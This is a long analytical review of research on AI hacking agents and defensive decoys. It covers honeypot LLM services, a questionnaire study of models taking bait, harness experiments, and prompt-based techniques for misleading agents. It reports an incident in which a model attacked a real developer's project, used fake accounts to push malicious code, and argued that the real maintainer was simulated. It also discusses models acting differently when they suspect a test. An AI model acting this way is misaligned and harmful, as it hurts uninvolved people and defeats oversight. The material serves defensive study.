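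Hammouchi and Lenzini designed InferD to answer every request from fixed sets of replies. They decided against a real model because it would cost money, attackers could misuse it, and its replies would be hard to reproduce. However, an attacker can expose the decoy by asking a question with a checkable answer. They expect only a small minority of the traffic to include such a test, and expect this weakness to affect only the most capable attackers.

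Data from *OllamaDrama* suggest that Hammouchi and Lenzini are too optimistic about visitors who send prompts. About 73% of the prompts sent to the decoys' main prompting address asked the model to do arithmetic, repeat something or spell a random string backwards. A typical one asks for 7 times 8, with only the number as the answer. These prompts were only about 13% of all requests, so Hammouchi and Lenzini may be right about traffic as a whole. But a scanner can send such a test as easily as a sophisticated attacker can, and the visitors who run these checks are the most likely to have a prompt worth capturing.

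Elzer and colleagues are also the only ones here who compared junk replies with better ones. Two of their decoys returned the same fixed text to any prompt. The other two kept track of what each visitor had done, repeated words on request and did simple sums. All four added delays to match a real server's timing, including almost a minute for loading a new model.

The table sets this comparison beside the other cases. Published accounts often leave out the decoy's side of the conversation.

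| Decoy | What it replied | Were the replies junk? | What the client did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec's AI service | Not given by Help Net Security or Infosecurity Magazine | Unknown | A second request came a day later from another address; no reaction to a reply is described |
| SANS's Ollama server | No tool calls; Security Arsenal gives no text | Unknown | Not given |
| Zenity Labs' server, Strix case | Not given | Unknown | Sent repeated commands to retry |
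| *OllamaDrama*, fixed replies | The same text to every prompt | Yes | 62.6% of visitors returned |
| *OllamaDrama*, tailored replies | Correct answers to simple requests | Partly | 68.6% of visitors returned |
| HIVE-AI | Not given by Elzer and colleagues | Unknown | Not given |
| Wiz's AI platforms | Commands really ran | No, for the commands | Went on to install miners |

A "visitor" in the two *OllamaDrama* rows is one address contacting one decoy, and each row covers more than 2,000 of them. The gap of six percentage points would be too large for chance if the visitors were independent, but one scanner can use many addresses. The gap also doesn't show that junk drove visitors away. Only 1,013 of the 2,793 addresses used the main prompting endpoint, and a return visit could be another request for the list of models. The decoys with fixed replies received more than twice as many requests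 as the others, about 203,000 against 88,000. Elzer and colleagues associate the higher volume with automated retries. A program that keeps resending a request because it never gets a usable answer would look persistent in the log.

The Strix case is ambiguous in the same way. Zenity Labs thinks the repeated commands to retry suggest a live operator steering the attack, but a harness can also retry automatically after an error. Zenity Labs also says its sensors blocked the attempt, so the client may have been reacting to the block.

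Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoys with far more realistic behaviour. They included LiteLLM gateways and several platforms for building agents, and attackers could run commands on them. In one kind of attack, the attacker sent a platform's own AI agent a prompt designed to make it run a command. The command contacted an address the attacker controlled, which confirmed that it had run. The attacker then fetched another script and, in successful sessions, installed a miner. These clients clearly continued because of the responses they received. However, Wiz did not capture the prompts, and the one it prints is a reconstruction.

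Attackers also asked some of Wiz's gateways to name the model behind them. Wiz thinks the answer helps an attacker decide whether to steal the keys, use the model or move on. Wiz does not report what the decoys answered, what the attackers chose to do, or whether the attackers were using agents.

The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, another platform for building agents, and published its analysis on 19 October 2026. One attacker stole credentials from the decoy and then submitted real reconnaissance material to its AI agent, trying to turn it into a hacking assistant. Sekoia calls this an attempt, so it is unclear how useful the agent's replies were or whether they affected what the attacker did next.

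The decoy tool server that OffSeq describes offers better evidence of what visitors did after receiving a reply. They ran 628 shell commands and looked in its store of secrets 248 times. Three stolen credentials were later used against a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to try to run AI models. It is unclear from the summary whether the visitors were people, scripts or agents.

Some harnesses are also built to handle unreliable output from a model, which limits what a fake model could achieve with false replies. Clark's tool required replies in a strict format. One version of its controlling prompt allowed the model only to propose attacks, while a separate program checked whether they had worked. A decoy that falsely reported a successful break-in would have wasted some of the tool's time, but the checking program would have rejected the claim.

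## Questionnaires: do models spot a trap, and do they avoid it?

Fake AI services provide little evidence of how an attacker's model would judge a suspicious file. Researchers can test this more directly by showing a model a snapshot of a computer system and asking which parts it would attack. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) tested 21 models this way in *Honeyquest for LLMs*. The models took the bait about twice as often as people had in an earlier experiment. Even when a model's reasoning mentioned a trap, it usually took the bait.

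The security company Horizon3, where Prinos, Brush and Denton work, concludes that a model's awareness of a trap is "decoupled" from its behavior. That conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers counted awareness and on what a mark in a questionnaire means.

### The questions and the answers

Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) wrote the 174 questions in *Honeyquest* for human participants. Each question shows text that an intruder might see while exploring a web application: a list of files, a configuration file for the Apache web server, the headers of a server's response, or a log of requests. Eighty of the texts are neutral, 23 contain a real weakness, such as an outdated server version, and 71 contain a decoy. One decoy is a file called `passwords.txt`, and another is a header that seems to leak the path to an internal server.

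Participants put an exploit mark on any line they would like to examine or attack, and a trap mark on any line they would avoid. They can mark as many lines as they like, or none. An exploit mark on a decoy counts as taking the bait.

The models came from 10 providers and included versions of Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Llama, as well as a few small models tuned for security work. According to *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, a blog post about the study by hrbrmstr (2026), each model got one fixed prompt and answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The 10,962 answers work out to three per model for each question. The human figures below come from the 47 participants in the original experiment.

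| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Took the bait, all decoys | 37% | 78.5% |
| in file listings | 42% | 82% |
| in Apache configuration files | 54% | 87% |
| in response headers | 36% | 84% |
| in request logs | 30% | 70% |
| Marked the real weakness | 44% | 77.6% |

Horizon3's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers*, presents the "recognition–action gap" as the most important finding. When a model's reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Across the 21 models, recognition and avoidance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08, p = 0.73). Claude Opus 4.8 identified a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took the bait 73% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick identified one in 10% and took the bait 68% of the time.

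All 21 models took the bait more often than the average person. The lowest rate was 61%, for Kimi K2 Thinking, and four models reached 92%. Horizon3 concludes that capability gives no protection, but newer versions did better in two model families. Claude Opus fell from 92% in 4.6 to 77% in 4.7 and 73% in 4.8, and GPT fell from 82% in 5.4 to 72% in 5.5. Kimi did worse, rising from 61% in K2 Thinking to 92% in the newer K2.5.

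### Some decoys look exactly like real weaknesses

The models marked both decoys and real weaknesses far more often than people did. People marked real weaknesses a little more often than decoys (44% against 37%), while models marked the two at almost the same rate. A participant who marks anything that looks interesting would be expected to produce the same pattern. Testing this explanation would require knowing how often the models marked something in the neutral texts, which the white paper doesn't report. People did so in 44% of their answers to neutral questions.

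Some decoys looked the same as real weaknesses. A file called `private-key.pem` was a real weakness in one question and a decoy in others. People marked it for attack 67% of the time when it was real and 66% when it was a decoy. For `backup.tar.gz`, the rate was 61% in both cases. Kahlhofer and colleagues acknowledge that participants often cannot tell a weakness from a decoy without more context, so they measured only what attracted participants, not whether they identified each item correctly.

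A model that marks a fake private key has not necessarily made a mistake, because an attacker who ignored every such file would also miss the real ones. The 78.5% is good evidence that decoys attract models, which is what matters to a defender who wants an alarm, but weak evidence that models are easily fooled.

### How fair the comparison with people is

Horizon3 calls the 47 participants "human red-teamers", people who attack systems to test them. Thirty-five were security professionals, most of whom build security products. The other 12, mostly graduate students, played in hacking competitions. Kahlhofer and colleagues argue that such people have skills close to those of real attackers, but the participants are not a sample of expert intruders.

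The people and the models also answered under different conditions. The people were volunteers who spent a median of 19 seconds per question and answered an average of 76 of the 174 questions. A person who is tired or in a hurry may leave a line unmarked, and every unmarked decoy lowers the human bait rate. The models answered every question, and an extra mark took them almost no effort. Both groups knew to look for traps, which made them more alike on this point than the groups in many studies of deception. The researchers had told the people that some texts contained traps, and the models' task included looking for them.

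Horizon3 has a commercial interest in the result. The download page for its white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), offers a demonstration of NodeZero, the company's product for finding weaknesses in customers' systems. Some of Horizon3's descriptions also overstate the data. According to the white paper, every model took the bait more often than "the best human attackers", but the human figure of 37% is an average over all the participants' answers. The download page uses the more accurate phrase "human baseline".

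The white paper also contains a more serious error about obvious bait. Its argument that decoys need not be subtle is based on a comparison in which models took obvious keys and credentials 83–100% of the time, while people supposedly recognised the same bait 46–66% of the time. In the original data, those two percentages match how often people attacked such files: 46% for `passwords.txt` and 66% for `private-key.pem`. People recognised decoys in only 15% of their answers overall. They marked `passwords.txt` as a trap 49% of the time, so some bait is too obvious for people, but obvious bait generally worked on them rather well.

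Horizon3 sponsored Big Technology's interview *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, in which the company's chief executive, Snehal Antani, said that AI clicks on decoys 92% of the time. That is the rate for the four most susceptible models, not the average. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* gives the correct average and reports Antani's concession that a capable attacker may still recognise the deception.

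None of this makes the basic bait rates wrong. The questionnaire is open source, so other researchers can repeat the test. But its questions have been public since 2024, so some of the models may have been trained on them, with unknown effects on their answers.

### What counted as recognising a trap

The human and model figures for recognition measure different things. A person counted as recognising a decoy if they put a trap mark on it. For models, the researchers looked for recognition in the reasoning text. A person who thought "this may be a trap, but I'll try it" and placed an exploit mark would be recorded as taking the bait, but not as recognising the trap. Some participants apparently did think this way, as they told Kahlhofer and colleagues afterwards that they had suspected traps in every question and felt they had "better mark too much than too little". People may therefore also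 recognise traps without avoiding them, but nobody recorded their reasoning.

The white paper does not explain how the researchers coded the models' reasoning. They may have counted any mention of traps, or only a statement that the planted line was one. The three quotations that it attributes to named models show how much this matters, because in none of them does the model clearly identify a planted trap and then attack it:

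- Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a planted line after writing "Nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait". A search for words such as "bait" would count this as recognition, although the model had denied seeing any.
- Kimi K2.5 called lines 11 and 12 classic canaries and attacked the decoy on line 10. Fewer than 5% of the decoy questions had more than one annotated line, so lines 11 and 12 may well have been harmless. Either way, the model expressed no suspicion of the line it attacked.
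- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a line that advertised version 1.0.3 of the Apache server, which it thought was "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". In the original questionnaire that line is a real weakness. The model may have marked a decoy elsewhere in the same text, but the quoted reasoning is about a sensible target.

In one clear case from the white paper, an unnamed model called `passwords.txt` an obvious honeypot and still marked it for attack. hrbrmstr also retells this case, but says the 73% covers cases in which the model had flagged "something" as suspicious. If so, many of the supposed failures could resemble the Kimi example.

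False alarms are another problem, because a model that has to look for traps will tend to write about them. Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its answers on decoys, but the white paper doesn't report how often models mentioned them in answers to neutral questions. If that rate were also 98%, the result on decoys would not show any ability to tell the two apart. People put trap marks on 15% of the texts with decoys and 9% of the neutral ones, so their suspicion was only slightly better than random. A joke about penguins in a response header drew as many trap marks as any decoy line.

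The near-zero correlation between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with 21 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5. More importantly, it compares models that mention traps often with models that rarely do, so it can't show whether a particular model becomes more careful about a line once it has called that line a trap.

The overall rates suggest that naming a trap might help models avoid it a little. Models attacked 73.4% of the traps they had named and 78.5% of all decoys. If both figures cover the same answers, the rate for decoys they had not named must be above 78.5%. For example, if models named a trap in half the cases, they attacked about 84% of the rest, ten percentage points more than when they named it. Part of that difference could come from differences between models. Opus 4.8's answers are not enough to check this within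 a single model, because it failed to mention a trap in only about four of its 213 answers (three to each of 71 decoy questions).

### When attacking a suspected trap is sensible

Even a model that recognises a trap correctly may have a reason to try it. Let p be the chance that a target is real, G the gain from attacking a real one, and C the cost of setting off an alarm. If leaving the target alone is worth zero, attacking pays on average when

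p × G > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as C < p × G / (1 − p)

If the target has a 30% chance of being real and the gain is 10, the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 0.7 × C, where C is the penalty for setting off an alarm. Attacking is therefore worthwhile on average when C is below about 4.3, even though the target is probably a trap.

In the questionnaire, nothing happens to a participant who marks a decoy for attack. A model that treats C, the penalty for an alarm, as zero should therefore mark every line that has any chance of being real. This would explain Opus 4.7's "worth probing" quite well, but it is a poorer explanation for the unnamed model that called `passwords.txt` an obvious honeypot. If a model is 99% certain that a line is a trap, attacking it makes sense only if C is below about 0.1, and the questionnaire let the model mark the line as a trap instead. Cases like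 that are the best evidence for Horizon3's reading, but the white paper does not separate them from cases of mild suspicion.

How much a real attacker loses by setting off an alarm depends on the attack. Someone who scans thousands of strangers' servers loses almost nothing when one turns out to be a decoy, while an intruder who has spent weeks getting into a single company may lose all of that work. A model that marks suspicious lines in a questionnaire could behave sensibly in the first situation and disastrously in the second.

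The human data also suggest that people mark an item in a questionnaire much more readily than they would attack it. An earlier team had placed files with tempting names on public file-sharing services, and Kahlhofer and colleagues used three of the names in their questionnaire. Attackers had tried to download the files in 22%, 9% and 5% of cases. Participants marked the same names in 51%, 43% and 17% of their answers. The order was the same, but the rates were two to five times as high. The questionnaire may therefore be good for comparing decoys but poor at predicting how often an attacker will touch one.

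A better test of the gap between spotting traps and avoiding them would ask the model for the probability that each line is a decoy and state a penalty for hitting one. If the model attacked fewer suspicious lines as the penalty rose, its suspicion would be guiding its actions. The order in which lines are marked could also help, because a careful attacker might leave a suspected trap until last. People numbered their marks, and when they marked a decoy along with other lines, the decoy came first only 36% of the time. Prinos, Brush and Denton also tested the order for models but left the result out of the white paper.

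*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* notes that researchers know comparatively little about how an attacking model's doubts about a target affect its decisions. Most experiments have tested the simpler question of how agents respond to a warning about decoys, as in Cordeiro and colleagues' adaptation of Honeyquest.

### Gaps between belief and action in other tasks

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in tasks where the right action is easier to define. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, they define the gap as the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs. In the example above, suppose the penalty for an alarm is 2. The expected value of attacking is then 3 − 1.4 = 1.6, so a model that attacks has no gap, even though it thinks the target is probably a trap. If the penalty is 10, the expected value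 is 3 − 7 = −4, and a model that attacks has a gap of 4. The 73.4% in the Honeyquest study can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

Okcu and colleagues treat this loss separately from the value of first checking whether a target is real. With an alarm cost of 10, an attacker that could check in advance would attack only real targets and gain 3 on average. Without checking, its best option is to stay away and gain nothing. Honeyquest participants can use an exploit mark for a line they want to examine, so some may have marked suspected traps because they wanted to check them.

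Okcu and colleagues had OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b move through a grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices. The average gap fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards. Some of the remaining gap may be measurement error, because the estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new positions, with four moves to choose from. In three examples that are easier to interpret, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it, which no trade-off could justify.

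The same experiment casts some doubt on using a model's reasoning to judge whether it recognized a trap. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, long before the model stated it. If models do the same in a questionnaire, a remark about a possible honeypot may come after the choice and not affect it.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found a gap between the beliefs of three open models and how they played in games with payoffs, including a form of poker. "Belief" here means information that a simple statistical tool can extract from a model's internal activity, and the model may be unable to use it. Acting optimally on these beliefs would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games, but writing them into the prompt did not consistently improve play. Models can evidently fail to use information in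 their prompt, which makes Horizon3's reading plausible, although these were fairly small models playing unrelated games.

### Whether decoys distract attackers from real weaknesses

Defenders also use decoys to draw attention away from real weaknesses. To test whether this works, Kahlhofer and colleagues showed people the same text twice, once with only a real weakness and once with a decoy added. In 216 pairs, people marked the weakness 87 times without the decoy and 68 times with it, a fall of 22% (p = 0.0013). Of the five kinds of decoy tested, only two, both fake response headers, had a significant effect on their own.

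For models, the corresponding change was a rise of 9.9%, which was not statistically significant. Horizon3 explains that an AI attacker works in parallel and takes both the bait and the real target. But this test involved no parallel work. A model could mark both lines in one answer, so marking the decoy did not stop it from marking the real target. During an attack, each request to a decoy uses time and money that the agent could have spent on something else.

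*AgentLSD* (2026) tested live agents on hacking challenges with added traps, and found that touching a decoy was associated with a much lower success rate for some models but not for others. DeepSeek-V4 agents solved 87% of the challenges when they touched a decoy and 85% when they did not. The corresponding rates were 70% and 92% for Gemma-4 31B, and 28% and 65% for GPT-OSS 120B. The GPT-OSS agents spent a median of about 14 steps on decoys, compared with about four for the other two models. These differences don't prove that the decoys lowered success rates, because an agent that is already stuck may be more likely to touch one. Still, the long detours make it likely that the decoys contributed.

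GPT-OSS 120B marked 79% of the decoys in the questionnaire, and as a live agent it touched a decoy in 47% of the runs that contained one. The traps were different in the two tests. The questionnaire also always shows the decoy, whereas a live agent may never reach it or may decide that it isn't worth a step. Ghifiardi's agent, for example, skipped every decoy after finding a genuine leaked key.

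## Experiments that change what the agent is told about decoys and tests

The Honeyquest study gave every model the same instructions, which included looking for traps, so it can't show how much those instructions mattered. Other researchers have kept the target fixed and changed what they tell the agent about what honeypots look like, how likely a machine is to be one, or whether the person under attack is real.

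### Explaining the signs of a honeypot

Cordeiro and colleagues built Rouxii, a harness in which a model makes the decisions and programs do the technical work. The model chooses from a fixed set of scanning programs, each of which always returns the same output for the same state of the target. The model then labels each service as a honeypot, real or absent. Half of the agents, the unaided group, saw only the raw output. The informed group also saw which parts of the output were known signs of honeypots, and got a rule for using those signs to reach a verdict.

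The researchers ran three open models (versions of DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with 27 to 32 billion parameters) against eleven network set-ups. Each set-up contained a Cowrie honeypot, a real SSH server or neither. It could also include up to two industrial honeypots, one imitating a controller and the other a petrol station's tank gauge. Twelve repetitions, plus comparison runs of two older attack harnesses, produced 1,544 reports.

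The informed agents correctly identified 97% of the honeypots, compared with 19% for the unaided agents. Chance can't explain the gap, because in the twelve repetitions the unaided agents never exceeded 24% and the informed agents never fell below 94%.

| Service | Unaided agents called it a honeypot | Informed agents called it a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Cowrie, posing as an SSH server | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
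| The fake controller's web page | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
| Industrial protocols of the fake controller and gauge | 9 of 648 (1%) | 623 of 648 (96%) |
| Real SSH server (a false alarm) | 7 of 142 (4.9%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

For the industrial decoys as a whole, including the web page, the rate rose from 11% to 97%. Yet both groups had almost the same evidence, since Rouxii's logs contain telltale signs in 853 of the unaided group's 857 industrial cases and in all 861 of the informed group's. The unaided agents received the odd replies but took them for those of a normal device.

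Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, not evidence, limits detection. They also call the problem a knowledge gap, which seems more accurate. Someone who has never seen a real tank gauge's output won't notice that a decoy's reply is wrong. The models did worst on industrial protocols, which probably appear much less often in their training data than SSH does. Without help, Gemma identified Cowrie all 48 times but missed all 288 industrial decoys.

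The harness had already marked the signs and supplied the rule, so the 97% result mostly shows that these models can apply a rule to labelled evidence. It doesn't show that a general warning to watch out for honeypots would have worked nearly as well.

A bigger problem with the industrial result is that none of the set-ups contained real industrial equipment, so an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored 100%. The 0.7% false-alarm rate comes from repeated tests of one kind of real SSH server, and Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they have no false-alarm rate for industrial devices. On SSH, at least, the informed agents raised fewer false alarms than the unaided ones, so they were not just calling everything fake.

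Even with these reservations, the experiment is bad news for anyone who relies on a default installation of a well-known honeypot. Researchers have published the signs that identify these honeypots, and an operator can add them to an agent's prompt or harness with almost no effort. A decoy built from scratch would not have published signs, and Rouxii has not been tested against one.

At the end of each run, the researchers also tested a much vaguer warning. They asked the agent for its next step, then told it that there were honeypots among the responses and asked again. The warning led unaided agents to avoid 23% of the targets they had planned to attack, and informed agents to avoid 40%. These targets included real services, so some of this caution was misplaced.

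Even after the warning, unaided agents proposed attacking 27% of the services they had themselves called honeypots, and informed agents proposed attacking 21%. Rouxii treats a honeypot as a target in its own right, and exploiting it was one of the permitted answers. Earlier in the run, informed agents had received a message from the harness that they needed to test the security of the honeypots they had found, and they had gone ahead in 655 of 663 decisions. An agent that recognises a decoy may still attack it, because its operator may want it to.

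### Deciding whether a suspect machine is worth the money

An operator with a small budget wastes money if the agent attacks a decoy, but loses a real target if the agent skips a machine that only looks like one. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie and colleagues gave an agent 20 machines that had already passed a check for vulnerabilities. Twelve were real and eight were honeypots. The agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini model, had to break into as many real machines as it could on a budget of $1 to $5 for model use.

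A program supplied by the researchers, not the model, judges whether a machine is genuine. It compares the machine's replies with those of known honeypots and real systems, and produces a score b between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the machine looks more genuine. The agent skips any machine that scores below 0.5. It ranks the others by

b × V − (1 − b) × P − μ × (money already spent on this machine)

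V is the severity of the machine's vulnerability, from 0 to 1, and P is the penalty for entering a honeypot, which the researchers set at 0.438. The weight μ rises when the agent is spending too fast. Apart from the last term, the formula weighs a possible gain against a possible loss, as in the questionnaire example. If V is 0.9 and the agent has spent nothing yet, a machine with a b of 0.8 scores 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.63, and one with a b of 0.5 scores 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23. The agent tries the more genuine-looking machine first and moves on if it becomes too expensive. After a break-in, another program checks the machine again, and the agent leaves if the result is suspicious.

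With $5 to spend, the agent broke into real machines 11 times over three runs. The maximum was 12, because it could break into only four of the real machines in each run. It succeeded nine times when the researchers divided the money equally between machines, and seven times when it picked targets at random. At $1, each method produced one success in three runs. A lead of two successes is weak evidence that the method is better than an equal split.

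The agent lost little of its $5 to honeypots, averaging 18 cents under the full method and 20 cents even when it chose at random. Failed attacks on real machines probably cost far more.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, again with $5 to spend. Without the check before entry, the agent had 10 successes instead of 11 and lost 61 cents to honeypots. Without the check after entry, it had eight successes. Without the penalty for money already spent, it had only one success in three runs. The penalty was therefore the most valuable part of the method. It makes the agent give up on expensive targets, so the agent will leave an unproductive decoy whether or not it suspects one.

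The check before entry rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the 12 real machines. A simpler check, based only on how a machine's software identifies itself, rejected three honeypots and one real machine. Wrongly rejecting real machines matters more when decoys are rarer than in this pool, where they made up 40%. In a network with 1,000 real machines and ten decoys, an attacker using the simpler check would discard about 83 real machines to avoid about four decoys, if the error rates stayed the same. The first check might have a similar problem, because rejecting none of 12 real machines is compatible with a true error rate as high as 22%.

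The check after entry was right in all 16 cases, but the researchers' setup made this easy. The check tests whether the machine can send data to a collector they control, which they had allowed for the real machines and blocked for the honeypots. Many careful organisations also restrict outgoing traffic from their real servers. An agent that relied on this check would break into such a server, mistake it for a honeypot and leave. Owners could also restrict outgoing traffic deliberately to make such agents leave.

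### A warning that slowed people down

The check in this experiment gives the agent information about particular machines, but people can react strongly even to a general warning that there might be decoys. The Tularosa study, summarised by Cordeiro and colleagues, tested 130 professional red-teamers, separately varying whether decoys were present and whether participants knew there might be any. Those who were warned made less progress and put in more effort, even though they could not reliably tell which systems were decoys.

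The Tularosa result seems to conflict with Rouxii, where knowing about honeypots helped the attacker, but the two groups received different information. The Tularosa warning gave people a reason to doubt every machine, including the real ones, and no way to resolve that doubt. The explanation in Rouxii resolved it, so false alarms on the real server fell instead of rising. Defenders therefore benefit when attackers know that decoys exist but not what they look like.

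In Rouxii, the final question that mentioned honeypots is the closest match to the Tularosa warning. It led agents to avoid a minority of targets, but they were only asked for a plan, whereas Tularosa measured how people's attacks actually went. Experiments that give agents a sceptical brief during a live attack are closer to Tularosa.

### Telling an agent that its target is real

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real target as fake. According to the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, AISI ran hacking exercises in July 2026 with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In one exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that, after the expected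 methods failed, the model noticed that a machine in the network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly concluded that a stranger's project there was part of the exercise and submitted malicious code to it. When the project's maintainer rejected the code, the model created fake accounts to argue that the code was safe. The maintainer refused again, and the session ran out of time.

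Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack at AISI to find out whether better information would have stopped it. They took a summary from just before the model submitted the code, of the kind a harness makes when a prompt grows too long, and added up to 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued its task for up to 50 turns, while another program generated the replies so that nothing reached the real GitHub. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

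After the researchers added about four of the facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs, a large improvement but still worrying given such a plain instruction.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The seventh, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

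The models answered the question about harm and carried out the attacks in separate runs, and they explicitly considered harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. In many runs they may not have considered whether they were hurting anyone, so the results don't establish that the models knew they were causing harm and attacked anyway.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this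 pattern "motivated reasoning". If the models were just careless, some of their mistakes should have favored the view that the maintainer was real.

A model's statement that something is fake is not reliable evidence of good judgment. Mythos 5 made such statements about a real person, apparently because they allowed it to continue. An agent in a honeypot experiment may call a server fake for the same reason and be right only by accident.

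Anthropic's own replays suggest that timing matters. According to Infobae, warning the model before the attack that its actions could hurt real people cut the share of runs in which it began the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of runs, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic attributes this to "momentum", meaning that the model's progress notes lead it to treat its approach as already approved. The AISI researchers may have seen no effect because they added their information when the model already had its malicious code ready to submit. A decoy that becomes recognizable only late in an attack may likewise have less influence than one that looks suspicious from the start.

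### Exercises and tests of conduct

In these replays, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from a particular point, against 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may account for part of it in Opus 5.5.

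The improvement isn't universal. In a different set of simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two of the company's earlier models, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

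"This is a test" can mean two things, with opposite effects on behavior. A model that thinks it is in a hacking exercise, where the targets are fake and nobody gets hurt, has a reason to attack more freely, while a model that thinks somebody is testing its conduct has a reason to hold back. Opus 5.5 often said it suspected that the researchers were evaluating its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and this suspicion generally goes with not attacking. Mythos 5 believed it was in an exercise and attacked. If a study counts both beliefs as "test awareness", awareness could appear to increase attacks, reduce them or make no difference, depending on how common each belief is.

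An agent that believes it is in an exercise also has a good reason to attack a decoy it has recognised. Designers of hacking exercises plant weaknesses for contestants to find, so a planted item may be the intended route to the goal. In the AISI study, one model applied this reasoning to the maintainer's public profile, writing that exercise designers plant such things "to signal the intended attack path". Setting off an alarm also has no consequences in an exercise, as in the questionnaire, so even a slim chance of a gain is worth taking.

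This affects how to read laboratory studies of honeypots, because researchers often tell their agents that they are in an exercise. Rouxii's prompt, for example, described an authorised penetration test in a controlled laboratory. Under that description, it was reasonable for an agent to attack a known decoy. The same model might be more careful if its operator told it that an alarm would end the operation.

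Prompts captured from real attack tools call the work authorised, so a criminal's agent may also believe it is in an exercise. Operators can also create this belief by mistake. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Restraint in a laboratory is harder to interpret. If a model suspected a test of its conduct in 90% of laboratory runs, never attacked in those, and attacked in half of the others, its measured attack rate would be 5%. If the same model suspected a test in only 10% of its sessions outside the laboratory, its attack rate there would be 45%. Nobody has measured these rates for a real model in criminal use. The example also assumes that the suspicion causes the restraint, but a model that often mentions tests could also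 be more careful in general.

Honeypot experiments are especially likely to make agents suspect a test, because a clumsy decoy makes the whole environment look artificial. The same odd reply from a server can make one model suspect a honeypot and another suspect a test of its conduct. If both leave the server alone, researchers will record that both avoided the bait, but only the first would be likely to avoid it when working for a criminal. To distinguish these cases, researchers could give agents the same decoy but different briefs, and check which suspicion each agent expresses before it turns away.

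Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote this in July while attacking a real person, and some models write it during ordinary use.

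## Laboratory attacks on decoys: what agents believe and report

A model that marks a decoy in a questionnaire loses nothing and gets no response. In a live trial, each step uses part of the agent's budget and the target system responds, so the agent can test a suspicious password by trying to log in with it. At the end, the agent reports to its operator, and the researchers can check the report's accuracy because they know which secrets are fake. They can also find out whether decoys kept the agent away from a real weakness.

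### Planted text against older and newer agents

Decoys looked extremely powerful in an early trial. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) devised 15 techniques for misleading an agent, mostly by planting text in files, web pages and service banners. The text included claims that the machine had no vulnerabilities and lists of many false ones, meant to clutter the agent's notes. PentestGPT, a security-testing harness running OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacked each of 11 practice machines three times without the planted text and three times with ten planted items.

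Without the text, PentestGPT completed the initial break-in in 14 of 33 attempts. With it, the agent failed every time and never identified a way in. The paper's abstract reports this as a 100% success rate for the text on 11 machines, which is a little generous because on three of them the agent had failed at both the break-in and the later step to administrator rights even without the text.

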